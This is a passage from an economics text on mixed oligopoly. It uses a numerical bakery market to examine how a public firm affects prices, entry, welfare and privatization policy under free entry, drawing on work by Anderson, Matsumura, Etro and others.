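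In another common model, where demand for each product is a straight line, only half of the result holds. Entry still keeps total sales steady, but buyers' surplus also depends on how those sales are divided among products, because part of it grows with the square of each product's sales. If one product selling 20 units replaces two selling 10 each, the sum of the squares rises from 200 to 400. Buyers are then better off with the larger public firm, because its lower price is worth more to them than the variety they lose.

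Models in which neutrality holds are popular largely because they are easy to solve, so one should be careful about basing policy on them. Anderson and colleagues show that in such a model a merger is good for society whenever it is profitable, which would give competition authorities no reason to block profitable mergers. They describe such results as "baked in" to the assumptions about what buyers want.

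### Entrants with different costs

The two equations describe the private firm that just breaks even. If every potential entrant has the same costs, that firm is the same however many others enter. If costs differ, a larger public firm drives out the highest-cost rivals, leaving a break-even firm with lower costs that can survive at a lower price. The price then falls, and fewer private firms leave than the displacement formula predicts.

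Suppose the seven private bakers have good sites that cost 120 to set up, while any other site costs 150. When all eight firms maximize profit, the price is 20, the seven earn 30 each and a ninth firm still stays out. If the eighth firm becomes public, the price falls to 18.2. The seven still earn about 4 each and no firm leaves, so buyers keep their gain of 147 permanently. This gain comes mainly from the profits that the seven made from their sites.

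If entry costs rise gradually from one firm to the next, the result is in between. Suppose the seventh private firm pays 150 to enter, the sixth 130, the fifth 110 and so on. The price then settles at about 19.2, and about 0.6 of a rival leaves instead of one. We treat firms as divisible here to show how the adjustment is split between the price and the number of rivals. Anderson and colleagues prove the general version, in which a more aggressive established firm raises total output and reduces the number of active firms. Under these conditions, a merger without cost savings lowers total output and harms buyers even in the long run, so competition authorities again have a reason to examine such mergers.

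Neutrality also fails if the public firm changes the entrants' own costs. For example, the public bakery might lower the cost of entry from 150 to 104 by publishing its recipes and training apprentices. With 104 in place of 150 in the second equation, the price falls to about 16.7 and the number of private rivals rises from six to eight, which is as many as there would be without the public firm.

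### A small pool of entrants

Neutrality holds only if at least one marginal entrant is in the market and at least one is waiting outside. If only a few firms can enter, they earn profits, and a public firm can reduce those profits without driving any of them out.

If only four private firms know how to bake, the price is 33.3 and each earns 267. A public firm that prices at marginal cost brings the price down to 25. The private firms still earn about 84 each, so all four stay, the number of competitors rises to five, and buyers gain permanently. A fifth firm that maximized profit would have lowered the price only to 28.6.

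The price also changes if the public firm becomes so large that no private firm is left. Suppose it could make any amount at a fifth of its rivals' production cost. At a price of 20, it would want to sell 100 units, which is more than buyers would take. All the private firms leave, so entry no longer keeps the price at 20, and it falls to 16.7. With no rivals left to displace, any further expansion by the public firm lowers the price.

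In the first case, the price falls because no other firms are waiting to enter. In the second, it falls because no private firms remain that could exit. An industry with high profits and few capable firms resembles the first case, so the displacement formula overstates how many firms a public competitor keeps out of it.

### Whole firms

In the numerical market, the public firm's 20 units equal the output of two private firms, so the remaining rivals fill the gap exactly. When the outputs don't match this neatly, the price can end up higher than it would have been without a public firm.

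Suppose the public firm commits to making 11 units, one more than a private firm. The formula gives 6.9 private rivals. A seventh would lose about 3, so only six enter, one fewer than if the public firm made 10 units, and each earns about 36. The price is 22.25, and buyers are about 177 worse off than at a price of 20.

The error can only make the price too high, not too low. As long as the public firm leaves room for at least one private firm, the price cannot stay below 20, because that firm would lose money. Anderson and colleagues show that, if firms produce less when their rivals produce more, total output cannot fall short of the neutral level by more than one entrant's output. Here, total output is therefore between 70 and 80, and the price is between 20 and 30.

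The true gap is often much smaller than the general bound. In one of their examples, the price is 1 minus total output, and a firm's only cost is its entry cost. If that cost is 0.01, nine firms break even and produce 0.9 in total. The bound allows total output to fall to 0.8, but if one firm is missing, the other eight produce more and the total falls only to 0.889.

The fact that the number of firms must be whole matters most when entrants are large compared with the market. If entry in the numerical example cost 1.5, private firms would make one unit each and the price would lie between 2 and 3. Neutrality holds at best approximately when the market has room for only a few firms.

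### Buyers who spend the profits

So far, the public firm's profits have had no effect on demand. This would be the case if, for example, the town's taxpayers owned the firm and spent the 50 they received on something other than bread. If they buy more bread when they are richer, a profitable public firm increases demand, and total output rises above the neutral level.

As an exaggerated example, suppose the extra income raises demand by 10 per cent at every price. Each firm's output now has a smaller effect on the price, so firms produce more and spread their entry costs over more units. The price falls to about 19.7, and the number of private rivals rises from six to about 6.7. If taxes to cover the public firm's losses instead cut demand by 10 per cent, the price rises to about 20.4 and the number of rivals falls to just over five.

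Anderson and colleagues find that, with these income effects, buyers who also receive the firms' profits are better off exactly when total profits rise. They use this to explain a model by Shimomura and Thisse in which an additional large firm lowers the overall price level even though small firms can enter freely. The large firm's profits raise incomes and therefore demand, which explains the apparent conflict with neutrality.

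The effect must be small in most single markets. The public firm's profit of 50 is about 3 per cent of the 1,600 that buyers spend on bread, and they would spend most of that 50 on other things. The effect could be larger if the public sector makes up a large part of the economy.

### Products with close neighbours

The result that a public firm does not affect buyers of differentiated products depends on the assumption that a new product takes the same fraction of sales from every existing product. In practice, a new product often takes a larger fraction from its closest substitutes. A new rye bakery takes customers mainly from other rye bakeries, and a new shop takes them mainly from shops nearby.

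A public firm then mainly affects its neighbours. Suppose some people eat only rye bread, and its price is 30 minus the number of loaves for sale. There is room for one private rye bakery, which makes 10 loaves, charges 20 and breaks even. A public rye bakery that prices at marginal cost drives it out and charges 15. No private baker can profitably enter to bring the price back to 20, however many are willing to bake white bread. Rye eaters gain permanently, though the public bakery loses 37.5, and the price of white bread does not change.

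A public firm can also make some customers worse off while the number of firms hardly changes. If a public bakery sells cheap white bread on a street where the nearest competitor sells rye, the rye bakery may lose enough casual customers to close. New bakeries might then open in other parts of town, where there is more room, so the total might hardly change, but the people who wanted rye would be worse off.

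No general rule gives the direction of the effect in these cases. Anderson and colleagues note that models of localized competition are mostly intractable beyond simple symmetric cases or a few firms, and that they can give quite different results. Whether a public firm helps or harms buyers then depends on which private firm it displaces, and we cannot tell that from the number of firms in the market.

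## Should the public firm act like a profit maximizer?

In the numerical market, free entry returns the price to 20 whatever the public firm does, so buyers' surplus stays at 3,200 in the long run. The private firms break even in any case, so the public firm can change welfare only by changing its own profit.

Let *q*₀ be its output, *c*₀(*q*₀) its production cost and *K*₀ its entry cost, and let *p* be the price under free entry. Welfare is then

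*W* = *CS* + *pq*₀ − *c*₀(*q*₀) − *K*₀,

where consumer surplus *CS* and the price *p* are constants. One more unit changes welfare by the price minus the public firm's marginal cost, so the firm should expand until the two are equal. It would do the same to maximize its own profit if it treated the price as fixed, as a wheat farmer does. In the numerical market its marginal cost equals its output, so it makes 20 units. It takes in 400, spends 200 on production and 150 on entry, and earns 50. Welfare is 3,250, compared with 3,200 without a public firm.

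The rule does not require linear demand. Anderson and colleagues prove that when buyers' surplus depends only on the market total, a change in one established firm alters welfare by exactly as much as it alters that firm's profit.

### What society saves when a rival closes

An ordinary entrant's profit is a poor guide to whether its entry benefits society, because it leaves out the profit that rivals lose. The public firm also takes business from its rivals, but the marginal entrants were earning no profit, and when they close, society saves everything they would have spent.

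A private firm spends 50 on production and 150 on entry to make 10 units, or 20 per unit, which is also the price. Each unit that the public firm makes in a private firm's place therefore saves society 20 in private costs, and the switch is worthwhile as long as the public firm can make that unit for less than 20. At 20 units, the public firm spends 350 and replaces two private firms that would have spent 400 in total. Production costs 100 more because one firm makes all 20 units, but having one fewer firm saves 150 in entry costs.

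With the number of rivals fixed at seven, the same behaviour lowered welfare because the rivals stayed open and produced less. This saved only the marginal cost of each unit they no longer made, since their entry costs were already spent. Displacing rivals' output is wasteful when they stay open, but not when it displaces whole firms that just break even.

### Two meanings of maximizing profit

Matsumura and Kanda conclude that it is always optimal for the public firm to maximize welfare under free entry. In a Cournot market where firms sell an identical product, this leads to the same output as following the advice to maximize profit, although the two seem contradictory.

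A firm that maximizes welfare, taking its rivals' outputs as given, sets price equal to marginal cost and produces 20 units. A firm that maximizes profit, taking the price as fixed, does the same. A Cournot profit maximizer produces only 10 units because it accounts for the effect of its own output on the price.

De Fraja and Delbono meant this Cournot behaviour when they found that a public firm can do better by acting like a private one. This advice fails under free entry, because holding back output only lets another private firm enter. Partial privatization has the same problem. The best weight on profit against seven fixed rivals was 0.64, but if the public firm kept that weight after entry and exit, it would make about 12.2 units and welfare would be about 3,220. *An Analysis of Entry-then-Privatization Model* (Lee, Matsumura and Sato, 2017) restates Matsumura and Kanda's result that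 the optimal degree of privatization is zero when the private competitors are domestic.

The next table compares the objectives, with the price at 20 in every row.

| Objective of the public firm | Its output | Private rivals | Its profit | Total cost of all 80 units | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, taking rivals' outputs as given | 10 | 7 | 0 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Profit at the going price | 20 | 6 | 50 | 1,550 | 3,250 |
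| Welfare, taking rivals' outputs as given | 20 | 6 | 50 | 1,550 | 3,250 |
| The most output it can make without a loss | 30 | 5 | 0 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

The firm that maximizes welfare earns 50, while the one that maximizes Cournot profit earns nothing. Each takes the other firms' outputs as given when choosing its own. Because the profit maximizer produces less, a seventh rival enters, and that rival's output brings the price back down to 20.

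A public firm that expands until it breaks even produces too much. Its thirtieth unit costs 30 to make and replaces a private unit that would have cost society 20. The losses on its last ten units cancel the gain from the ten before. Sappington and Sidak (2003), in *Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises*, find that a public enterprise that cares less about profit may have a stronger incentive than a private firm to price below marginal cost. The firm in the last row does this, and a government that checks only whether the firm covers its costs would not detect the problem.

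Small errors in the public firm's output reduce welfare only slightly, however. In the numerical market, welfare is 3,250 minus half the square of the distance between the public firm's output and the best output, 20 units. An error of 2 units therefore lowers welfare by 2, and an error of 10 units lowers it by 50. At any output between 10 and 30 units, welfare is at least as high as it would be without a public firm.

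The rule is also easy to explain to a manager. *Long-Run Effects of Tax Policies in a Mixed Market* (Cato and Matsumura, 2012) quotes James Meade, who argued in 1944 that running a state plant is simpler than running a private one because the manager need only match the price to the cost of making one more unit. A bonus tied to actual profit would enforce this rule poorly. With six rivals each making 10 units, a manager could raise the firm's profit from 50 to about 117 by cutting output from 20 to 13.3 units. Once potential entrants came to expect the cut, more would enter and the gain would disappear.

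### A private leader can do the same

A private firm would also choose 20 units if it could commit to its output before others decided whether to enter. Knowing that entry would return the price to 20 whatever it produced, it would have no reason to restrict output. Etro (2007), in *Stackelberg competition with endogenous entry*, shows that when firms sell an identical product and marginal costs rise steeply enough, such a leader produces until its marginal cost equals the price. In an example with the same form of demand and costs as the numerical market, the leader produces twice as much as any other firm and replaces one entrant. In the numerical market, the leader would therefore produce 20 units alongside six followers and earn a profit of 50, and welfare would be 3,250.

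In this market, a government could get the whole benefit of a public firm from a private one with a head start, but only if the private leader can commit to its output. Once six followers have entered, the leader is tempted to cut output, just as the manager with a bonus is. If the followers expect it to do so, the market returns to eight equal firms. Etro concedes that a leader's commitment may not be credible in the long run, and suggests that it is more plausible where output is hard to change within a season or where the leader has already spent money on research. A public firm that maximizes welfare needs no such commitment in the Cournot game, because it still prefers to make 20 units when six rivals make 10 each.

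Etro also allows a fractional number of followers. If the number must be whole, a profit-seeking leader would make slightly more than 20 units, so that the sixth follower could not cover its costs and would stay out. The price would rise to about 22.9 and the leader's profit to about 107. Welfare would be even higher, at about 3,312, because one fewer firm would pay the entry cost, but buyers would be about 224 worse off.

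Buyers can lose much more if marginal cost does not rise with output. In *Aggressive leaders*, Etro (2006) finds that a leader with constant marginal cost expands until nobody else enters. Suppose that every unit costs 10 to make, entry costs 100 and the price is again 100 minus total output. Without a leader, eight firms enter and the price is 20. A leader would make 70 units, just enough to keep followers out, and sell them at 30. Buyers lose 750 because the entrants that kept the price at 20 are gone, but the leader earns 1,300, so welfare rises by 550.

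### When a public firm is worth having

Even if a public firm chooses its best output, society may be worse off than it would be without the firm. Matsumura and Kanda find that a mixed market is better than a purely private one if and only if the public firm does not make a loss. This is because welfare in the private market equals consumer surplus, while the mixed market has the same consumer surplus plus the public firm's profit.

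Suppose the public firm's entry cost is 250 instead of 150, perhaps because it has to follow expensive procurement rules. It should still make 20 units if it enters, because the entry cost does not affect the cost of the next unit. But it now loses 50, and welfare is 3,150. Two private firms would make the same 20 units for 400, while the public firm spends 450, so the government would do better to leave the market to private firms.

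A public firm can be somewhat less efficient than its rivals and still cover its costs. In the numerical market, its entry cost could be as high as 200. Alternatively, its production costs could be up to a third higher than a private firm's at every level of output. With production costs a third higher, it would make 15 units and just break even.

The test does not work while the number of rivals is fixed. With seven fixed rivals, the public firm passed by making a profit of about 15, but welfare fell because it also includes the rivals' losses. A government that applied the test to the first few years of accounts could therefore keep a public firm that was doing harm, or misjudge one whose effect on entry had not yet appeared.

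Past spending also complicates the test, because a loss that includes unrecoverable costs may not be a reason to close a public firm, even if it is a reason not to build the same firm again. Suppose the firm has already paid its entry cost of 250 and could recover none of it by closing. The relevant profit is then the 200 it earns before entry costs. Closing it would save the 200 it spends on production, but private entrants would spend 400 to replace its output. The government should keep the firm running until its buildings and equipment need renewing, and then decide whether to spend another 250.

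The profit in the test must also include the gains and losses of everyone the firm affects. A public bakery that loses 50 is worth having if it provides benefits worth 60 to people who never buy its bread. If each extra firm does harm, keeping rivals out is another benefit of the bakery.

### Privatization when products differ

The no-loss test first came from a model with differentiated products in *Privatization and Efficiency in a Differentiated Industry* (Anderson, de Palma and Thisse, 1996; published in the *European Economic Review* in 1997). In the model, a government privatizes a public firm that competes with private ones. Prices rise at first because the public firm no longer holds them down. Later, new firms enter and buyers gain variety. The net effect is good if buyers' preference for variety is not too weak. If the public firm is making a loss, that is enough to conclude that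 privatization will raise welfare in the long run.

*Privatization and entries of foreign enterprises in a differentiated industry* (Matsumura, Matsushima and Ishibashi, 2007) analyzes the same model and extends it to foreign competitors. Each firm sells one variety and sets its price, and buyers spend a fixed total on all varieties. Demand has the CES form, so once entry has adjusted, buyers are equally well off with or without a public firm. The long-run gain from privatization therefore equals the public firm's loss before privatization.

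A second numerical example shows the two stages. Suppose a town's residents spend 1,500 a week on bread and see each bakery's loaf as a different product, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, so that if one loaf becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, its relative sales rise by about 2 per cent. A loaf costs 7 to make and a bakery costs 100 a week to keep open. Under free entry, eight private bakeries each charge 15 and break even.

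If one bakery maximizes welfare instead, it charges about 9.2. This is far below its rivals' price but still above marginal cost, because the bakery takes some of its customers from private bakeries that were earning a margin on them. The market supports about 6.4 private rivals, treating firms as divisible, and they still charge 15. The public bakery loses about 27.5 a week.

When the government privatizes the public bakery, every bakery's price goes to about 15.1. Buyers lose about 134 a week, the bakeries' combined profits rise by about 96, and welfare falls by about 39. The private bakeries are now making money, so others open until there are eight and the price is back to 15. Buyers are then as well off as before privatization, because the extra variety makes up for losing the cheap bread. The public bakery's weekly loss of 27.5 has also ended, so welfare is higher than before privatization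 by that amount.

A government that judged the sale after a year would probably call it a failure. Whether the later gain outweighs the early loss depends on how quickly firms enter, which a comparison of the short and long run doesn't show. In this example, if entry took two years and then happened all at once, the gains would take nearly three more years to make up for the losses, even without discounting.

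The example also qualifies Matsumura and Kanda's conclusion, which concerns Cournot competition. With differentiated products and price competition, maximizing welfare with rivals' prices taken as given is no longer the best rule. Under that rule, the public bakery counts the benefit of its low price to buyers but not the variety they lose as rivals leave. The profit rule still holds, provided the firm takes as given the market total that free entry restores. The public firm would then look almost exactly like a private one. In the bread example it would charge 14, the same price as Etro's private leader under this kind of demand, and make a profit of only about 0.4.

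A welfare-maximizing public firm does worse financially when buyers care more about variety. If entry costs are set so that eight private firms would break even in each case, the public firm loses 27.5 at an elasticity of substitution of 2, roughly breaks even at 5, and makes a small profit at 10. When products are close substitutes, private firms already charge little more than marginal cost, so the public firm's price is not far below theirs.

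The public firm is more likely to make a loss when foreigners own its private competitors. Matsumura and colleagues find that if foreigners own all the private firms, the public firm ignores their profits and prices at marginal cost. It then loses its entire entry cost, which would be 100 a week in the bread example, so privatization always helps in the long run.

In the abstract of an earlier, 1995 version of their paper, Anderson, de Palma and Thisse wrote that "Profitable firms should not be privatized", contrary to common practice. A year later, they wrote in the abstract only that such firms should not *necessarily* be privatized. The weaker wording is easier to defend because the proof that a profitable public firm raises welfare in the model relies on buyers being indifferent between a cheap public product and more variety. That indifference is a special property of this type of demand.

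### Waste and hidden support

A public firm that passes the no-loss test may still be badly run, because the test compares it with having no public firm. A firm that could have earned 50 but wastes all of it still passes.

In *Mixed Oligopoly and Entry*, the working paper behind their study of a public firm that maximizes output, Bennett and La Manna (2012) show how such waste can go unnoticed. They find that such a firm leaves welfare unchanged even if its costs are somewhat higher than its rivals'. In the numerical market, raising the firm's entry cost from 150 to 180 would lower its break-even output from 30 units to about 26.3. The firm would break even in both cases, so an outsider would have to know its cost curve to notice that the extra 30 in cost was wasted.

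Public ownership itself may also cause inefficiency. Managers who expect the government to cover any loss have less reason to avoid one, a problem economists call a soft budget constraint. *Privatizations in Developing Countries and the Government's Budget Constraint* (Auriol and Picard, 2004) weighs this problem against the higher prices that follow privatization in industries where larger firms have lower average costs. Where entry is free, privatization does not raise the price in the long run, so the soft budget constraint is a stronger reason to privatize.

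Subsidies can make a failing firm appear to pass the test. If the government gives 100 to the public firm with an entry cost of 250, the firm reports a profit of 50, but welfare is still 3,150 because taxpayers lose the 100. Free land, cheap loans and tax exemptions have the same effect and are harder to find in the accounts. To apply the test properly, the government must charge the firm what its land and capital would earn elsewhere.

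A public firm can also look successful by making entry harder. Sappington and Sidak write that raising rivals' costs and erecting barriers to entry may attract a public enterprise more than a private one. Suppose the public firm in the numerical market persuades the government to impose paperwork that costs each private entrant 100. The price rises to about 25.8, and the public firm's profit rises from 50 to about 183. Welfare falls from 3,250 to about 2,935, mostly because buyers pay more. Under the no-loss test, the higher profit would count as a success, although it comes from the barrier. The test is valid only if the public firm takes the conditions of entry as given.

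### Taxing entry instead

If the purpose of the public firm is to reduce excess entry, the government could charge firms an entry fee instead. In the numerical example, a fee of 156, the highest at which five private firms would still enter, would remove three surplus firms and raise welfare by 132. The public firm removes only one and raises welfare by 50.

Cato and Matsumura find that the best entry fee is positive with or without a public firm, but lower with one because the public firm already reduces the harm from excess entry. In the numerical example, if the number of firms can be fractional, the best fee without a public firm is about 139 and welfare is about 3,333. With a public firm that prices at marginal cost, the best fee is about 77 and welfare is about 3,313. A government that could set the ideal fee would therefore do better without this public firm, even though the firm is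 as efficient as its rivals.

The no-loss test gives the wrong answer in this case. With a fee of 156, the price is 28.6. A public firm pricing at marginal cost makes 28.6 units, displaces two of the five private firms and earns about 102 after paying the fee. Yet welfare is about 3,278, which is 54 lower than without the public firm. Cato and Matsumura show that with an entry fee the government must also count the fees that the displaced firms would have paid. Those two firms would have paid 312, which is 54 more than the 258 the public firm contributes in profit and fees.

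This is because the price no longer equals what a private firm's output costs society. With the fee, private firms need 28.6 per unit to break even, but 10.9 of this goes to the government and only 17.6 pays for production and entry. The public firm should expand only until its marginal cost is 17.6, well below the price, which would raise welfare slightly, to about 3,337. In general, it should produce until its next unit costs as much as the average unit made by the private firms that would leave. Without taxes or fees, this average cost equals the price.

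When entry is free, a subsidy for each unit sold is much less useful than a fee because it attracts more firms as well as encouraging output. In the numerical market, a subsidy of 1 per unit would lower the price to 19 but leave each private firm's output at 10. All of the extra output would come from new firms, and welfare would fall slightly. Cato and Matsumura find that with linear demand the best such subsidy is zero.

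Combining a subsidy with a licence fee works far better. The subsidy cancels each firm's incentive to hold back output, and the fee stops the subsidy from attracting too many firms. In the numerical market, the best combination is a subsidy of about 17.3 per unit and a fee of 300. Each firm then makes about 17.3 units, so its total subsidy equals its fee and the policy costs the government nothing. The price is 17.3, slightly fewer than five firms enter if the number of firms need not be whole, and welfare is about 3,418, the highest any policy could achieve. Cato and Matsumura prove that this works equally well with or without a public firm, as long as the public firm has the same costs as its rivals.

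These policies require the government to know the demand curve and the private firms' costs, and to collect the fee from every entrant. The public firm needs to know only the market price and its own costs, and when all firms sell an identical product, it does not make buyers pay more. A fee of 156 would cost buyers 649, so even a government that knew the right fee might struggle to persuade them to accept it.

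## What changes when the public firm decides after others have entered

The public firm's best result so far in the numerical market is 20 units of output, six private rivals and welfare of 3,250. Six rivals enter because they expect the public firm to make 20 units. But once they have paid their entry costs, a government owner that cares about welfare would prefer the firm to make fewer.

Suppose the government can sell part of the firm to private shareholders after six rivals have entered. The best weight on profit is then 0.6, and the public firm cuts its output from 20 units to 13.5. Each rival sees the sale and increases its output from 10 units to 10.8, and the price rises to 21.6. Buyers lose about 128, but the rivals gain about 152 in total, and welfare rises to about 3,274.

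The government's aim is the same, but the cost of private output has changed. Before entry, a private bakery's output costs society 20 per unit, because each firm has to spend 150 on setting up. After entry, that money has already been spent, so one more unit from a private bakery costs only 10. The public firm's twentieth unit costs 20, so it makes sense to shift some production to the private bakeries.

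*Flexible Privatization Policy in Free-Entry Markets* (2020), a set of University of Tokyo lecture slides, calls this problem time inconsistency. The best plan before entry is no longer the best plan afterwards, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Potential entrants can anticipate this change, and if they expect the public firm to hold back, more of them enter because the market looks more profitable.

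### Entry first, privatization second

Lee and colleagues model this in three stages. Private firms first decide whether to enter, the government then chooses the degree of privatization, and finally all the firms choose their outputs at the same time. In earlier models of free entry, the government chose before private firms decided whether to enter. We find the outcome by starting with the last stage and working backwards.

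In the last stage, the number of rivals and the public firm's weight on profit are both fixed. If that weight is higher, the public firm produces less and its rivals produce more, but not enough to make up the difference, so total output falls.

In the second stage, the government faces the same choice as in a market with a fixed number of rivals, so it always sells at least part of the firm. In the numerical market, its best weight against *n* rivals is again *n*/(*n* + 4).

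In the first stage, private firms enter until they break even. The two break-even equations from the long-run neutrality result still apply, so each private firm makes 10 units, total output is 80 and the price is 20. The public firm's output must satisfy two conditions. It has to fill the gap that the rivals leave, which is 80 − 10*n*, and it has to match the weight that the government will choose, which gives 20/(1 + *α*) with *α* = *n*/(*n* + 4). Setting the two equal gives

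*n*² − 5*n* − 12 = 0,

so about 6.8 rivals enter. The government chooses a weight of about 0.63, and the public firm makes about 12.3 units.

At this point the government has no reason to adjust the weight further. If the public firm made one unit less, society would lose about 7.7, because the unit is worth 20 and costs 12.3. The rivals would together make about 0.77 of a unit more. Each unit they make is worth 10 more than it costs, so society would gain about 7.7, which offsets the loss.

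Yet welfare is only about 3,220, which is 30 less than if the government had committed to a weight of zero. In both cases buyers pay 20 and the private firms break even, so the whole loss falls on the public firm, whose profit drops from 50 to 20. The government treats the number of rivals as given, although its own expected choice attracted the extra 0.8 of a firm.

Lee and colleagues prove that privatization goes too far for any public firm with domestic private rivals, under general demand and cost curves. Since free entry fixes the price and total output, a change in the weight *α* affects welfare only through the public firm's output *q*₀:

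d*W*/d*α* = (*p* − *c*₀′) × d*q*₀/d*α*,

where *c*₀′ is the public firm's marginal cost. A higher weight reduces the firm's output, so the last term is negative. The government's choice after entry always leaves the price above the public firm's marginal cost, so the first term is positive. Welfare would therefore rise if the weight were a little lower than the one the government chooses.

These figures allow a fractional number of firms. If the number must be whole, the loss may vanish or grow. With an entry cost of 150, a seventh rival would lose about 6 by entering, so it would stay out. The government could then hold back without a welfare loss, and welfare would be 3,274. But with an entry cost of 143, the seventh rival would enter and welfare would be about 3,258, compared with 3,299 if the government had committed to a weight of zero and only six rivals had entered.

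### Foreign rivals reverse the mistake

If foreigners own the private firms, the government has the opposite temptation. Once those firms have entered, it wants the public firm to produce a lot so that the price falls and more money stays in the country. Foreign firms foresee this and fewer of them enter, so the public firm's expansion achieves nothing, as in the earlier example with foreign rivals.

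In the numerical market with only foreign rivals, the public firm should still make 20 units. Because it ignores its rivals' profits, it must put a weight of 0.75 on its own profit to keep its output that low. If the government chose the weight after entry, it would choose about 0.40. The public firm would make about 33.9 units and lose about 47, and only about 4.6 rivals would enter. National welfare would be about 3,153.

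Between these cases, the two incentives can cancel out. Lee and colleagues prove that, with linear demand and costs of this form, there is a share of foreign ownership at which the government chooses the same level of privatization after entry as would be best if it chose before entry. In the numerical example, that share is one third. The government privatizes too much when the foreign share is below one third and too little when it is above.

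### Making the plan stick

Governments often decide in the order that Lee and colleagues assume. Japan opened its telecommunications market in 1985, then sold shares in the former monopolist, NTT, in stages from 1986 to 2016. The government began to relax entry restrictions in banking and life insurance in the 1970s, but did not start to privatize Japan Post's bank and life insurer until 2015.

A government whose firm has domestic rivals could try to bind itself by law not to sell too many of its shares in the firm. The law on NTT requires the Japanese state to keep more than a third of the shares. A similar rule required it to hold two thirds of Japan Tobacco, but in 2012 that minimum fell to one third. Entrants who expected the two-thirds minimum to last would have been wrong, so a legal minimum is credible only if entrants believe the government will leave it in place.

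With foreign rivals, the government needs to promise not to buy shares back. Lee and colleagues think this is easier because governments seldom renationalize firms that are not in financial trouble. The government can sell the right share before entry and rely on the political difficulty of reversing the sale. It might still buy shares back, as France did when it raised its stake in Renault from 15 to 19.4 per cent in 2015.

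Xu, Lee and Matsumura (2017), in *Ex-ante versus ex-post privatization policies*, had already compared privatizing before entry with privatizing after it. Lee and colleagues report that the 2017 paper found privatizing before entry to be better when demand is linear and firms have identical, rising marginal costs. The benefit comes from deciding early, so it disappears if the government can change its decision later.

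A partial sale before entry can sometimes help even if the government remains free to sell more. Sato and Matsumura (2018), in *Flexible Privatization Policy in Free-Entry Markets*, study a government that chooses the degree of privatization before entry and adjusts it afterwards. In their model, taxes impose costs on the rest of the economy, so money from the public firm is worth more to the government than its face value. If the government has already sold some shares, it receives less of the firm's profit and cares less about that profit when it decides again, which can offset the later temptation.

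Sato and Matsumura find that an early sale helps only when foreigners own a moderate share of the private firms. According to the University of Tokyo slides, it does not reduce the temptation to over-privatize when the foreign share is low. When the share is high, the government already tends to privatize too little, and an early sale makes that worse. An early sale therefore does not help in the domestic case, where the market in the numerical example loses 30.

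Selling in stages can also create a problem because the first sale distorts the second, as in the slides' two-period model with a fixed number of rivals. If foreigners own less than about 18 per cent of the rivals, the government ends up selling more than it would have chosen at the start. This result is for seven private rivals and the demand and production costs of the numerical market.

### Who produces first

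The public firm can also affect its rivals by producing before or after them. Ino and Matsumura (2009), in *What role should public enterprises play in free-entry markets?*, compare three orders of production after the private firms have entered. They find that welfare is highest when the public firm produces last and lowest when it produces first.

The next table applies their comparison to the numerical market. The public firm maximizes welfare throughout. The last column gives welfare with the number of private rivals fixed at seven.

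| Public firm produces | Price | Its output | Private rivals | Output of each rival | Welfare under free entry | Welfare with seven rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.0 | 12.3 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 3,220 | 3,202 |
| At the same time | 20.0 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 3,250 | 3,180 |
| Last | 18.4 | 18.4 | 5.2 | 12.2 | 3,350 | 3,225 |

The ability to commit first to a lower output raised welfare when the number of rivals was fixed at seven, but it lowers welfare under free entry. The first row is identical to the outcome of the entry-then-privatization model because in both cases the government in effect sets the public firm's output after the rivals enter but before they produce.

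Producing first is harmful only if entry has already happened. Etro's private leader also moves first, but it commits to its output before the other firms decide whether to enter, so it chooses 20 units. A public firm that could do this would also choose 20. In Ino and Matsumura's model, the public firm commits after entry, so its output influences how much its rivals produce but not how many of them enter.

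When the public firm produces last, it can no longer influence the other firms' decisions, so it has no reason to hold back and produces until its marginal cost equals the price. That alone would bring welfare back to 3,250. The other 100 of the gain comes from a change in what the private firms do.

If private bakers together make one more loaf, the public bakery responds to the lower price by making half a loaf less. Total output rises by only half a loaf, so the price falls half as much as it would if the public bakery's output were fixed. Because the private bakers expect this response, an extra loaf is now worth *p* − *q*/2 to each of them instead of *p* − *q*, and they produce more at any given price.

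Each private firm sets *p* − *q*/2 equal to its marginal cost, *q*, so the price is 1.5*q*. Its profit before the entry cost is 1.5*q*² − *q*²/2 = *q*². With an entry cost of 150, it breaks even at about 12.2 units and a price of about 18.4. Each firm spreads its entry cost over more units than before, so it can break even at a lower price, and fewer firms supply the market. Buyers gain about 132, while the public firm's profit falls from 50 to about 19.

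Long-run neutrality does not apply when the public firm produces last, because the order of production changes one of the two equations that determine the price. Ino and Matsumura note that some earlier results about privatization fail when private firms lead. In the numerical market, for instance, the price depends on the public firm's aim. If the firm produced last but maximized profit, it would offset only a third of any private expansion, and the price would be about 18.9.

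Producing last is still better when the number of firms must be a whole number. Five private rivals would enter, and welfare would be about 3,358. The order of the other two rows depends on the entry cost. With an entry cost of 150, six rivals would enter in both cases, and welfare would be 24 higher when the public firm produces first. With an entry cost of 143, producing first would again give the lowest welfare of the three.

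It is harder to arrange for the public firm to produce last. The private firms must commit to their output early, perhaps because they sign supply contracts months ahead and the public firm then meets the remaining demand. If they can revise their output after seeing the public firm's, they are no longer leaders in the sense the model requires.

### When one entrant attracts another

In every example so far, an extra private firm has reduced the profits of the others. This need not happen if the government responds to entry by privatizing more. Haraguchi and Matsumura (2018), in *Multiple Long-Run Equilibria in a Free-Entry Mixed Oligopoly*, study a market where each firm has a constant marginal cost and the public firm's is slightly higher than its rivals'. The stages are the same as in the entry-then-privatization model.

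In this example, the price is again 100 minus total output. Each private firm pays 100 to enter and 10 for each unit it makes, while the public firm pays 12 per unit. The table shows the outcome for different numbers of private firms, after they have entered and the government has chosen the best weight on profit.

| Private firms | Weight on profit | Price | Profit of each private firm |
|---|---|---|---|
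| 0 | 0 | 12.0 | – |
| 1 | 0.02 | 14.0 | −84 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 16.0 | −64 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 18.0 | −36 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 22.0 | 44 |
| 6 | 1 | 21.5 | 32 |
| 7 | 1 | 20.2 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 19.2 | −15 |

Up to the fifth firm, each entrant raises both the price and the profits of the firms already there. If the public firm makes one unit less, a single private rival replaces half of it, while five replace five sixths, at a lower cost per unit. The government therefore has more reason to reduce the public firm's output as the number of private firms grows. Haraguchi and Matsumura (2020), in *Lack of commitment to future privatization policies may lead to worst welfare*, describe the same incentive. Once the government has fully privatized the firm, it cannot reduce the firm's output any further, and additional entry lowers profits in the usual way.

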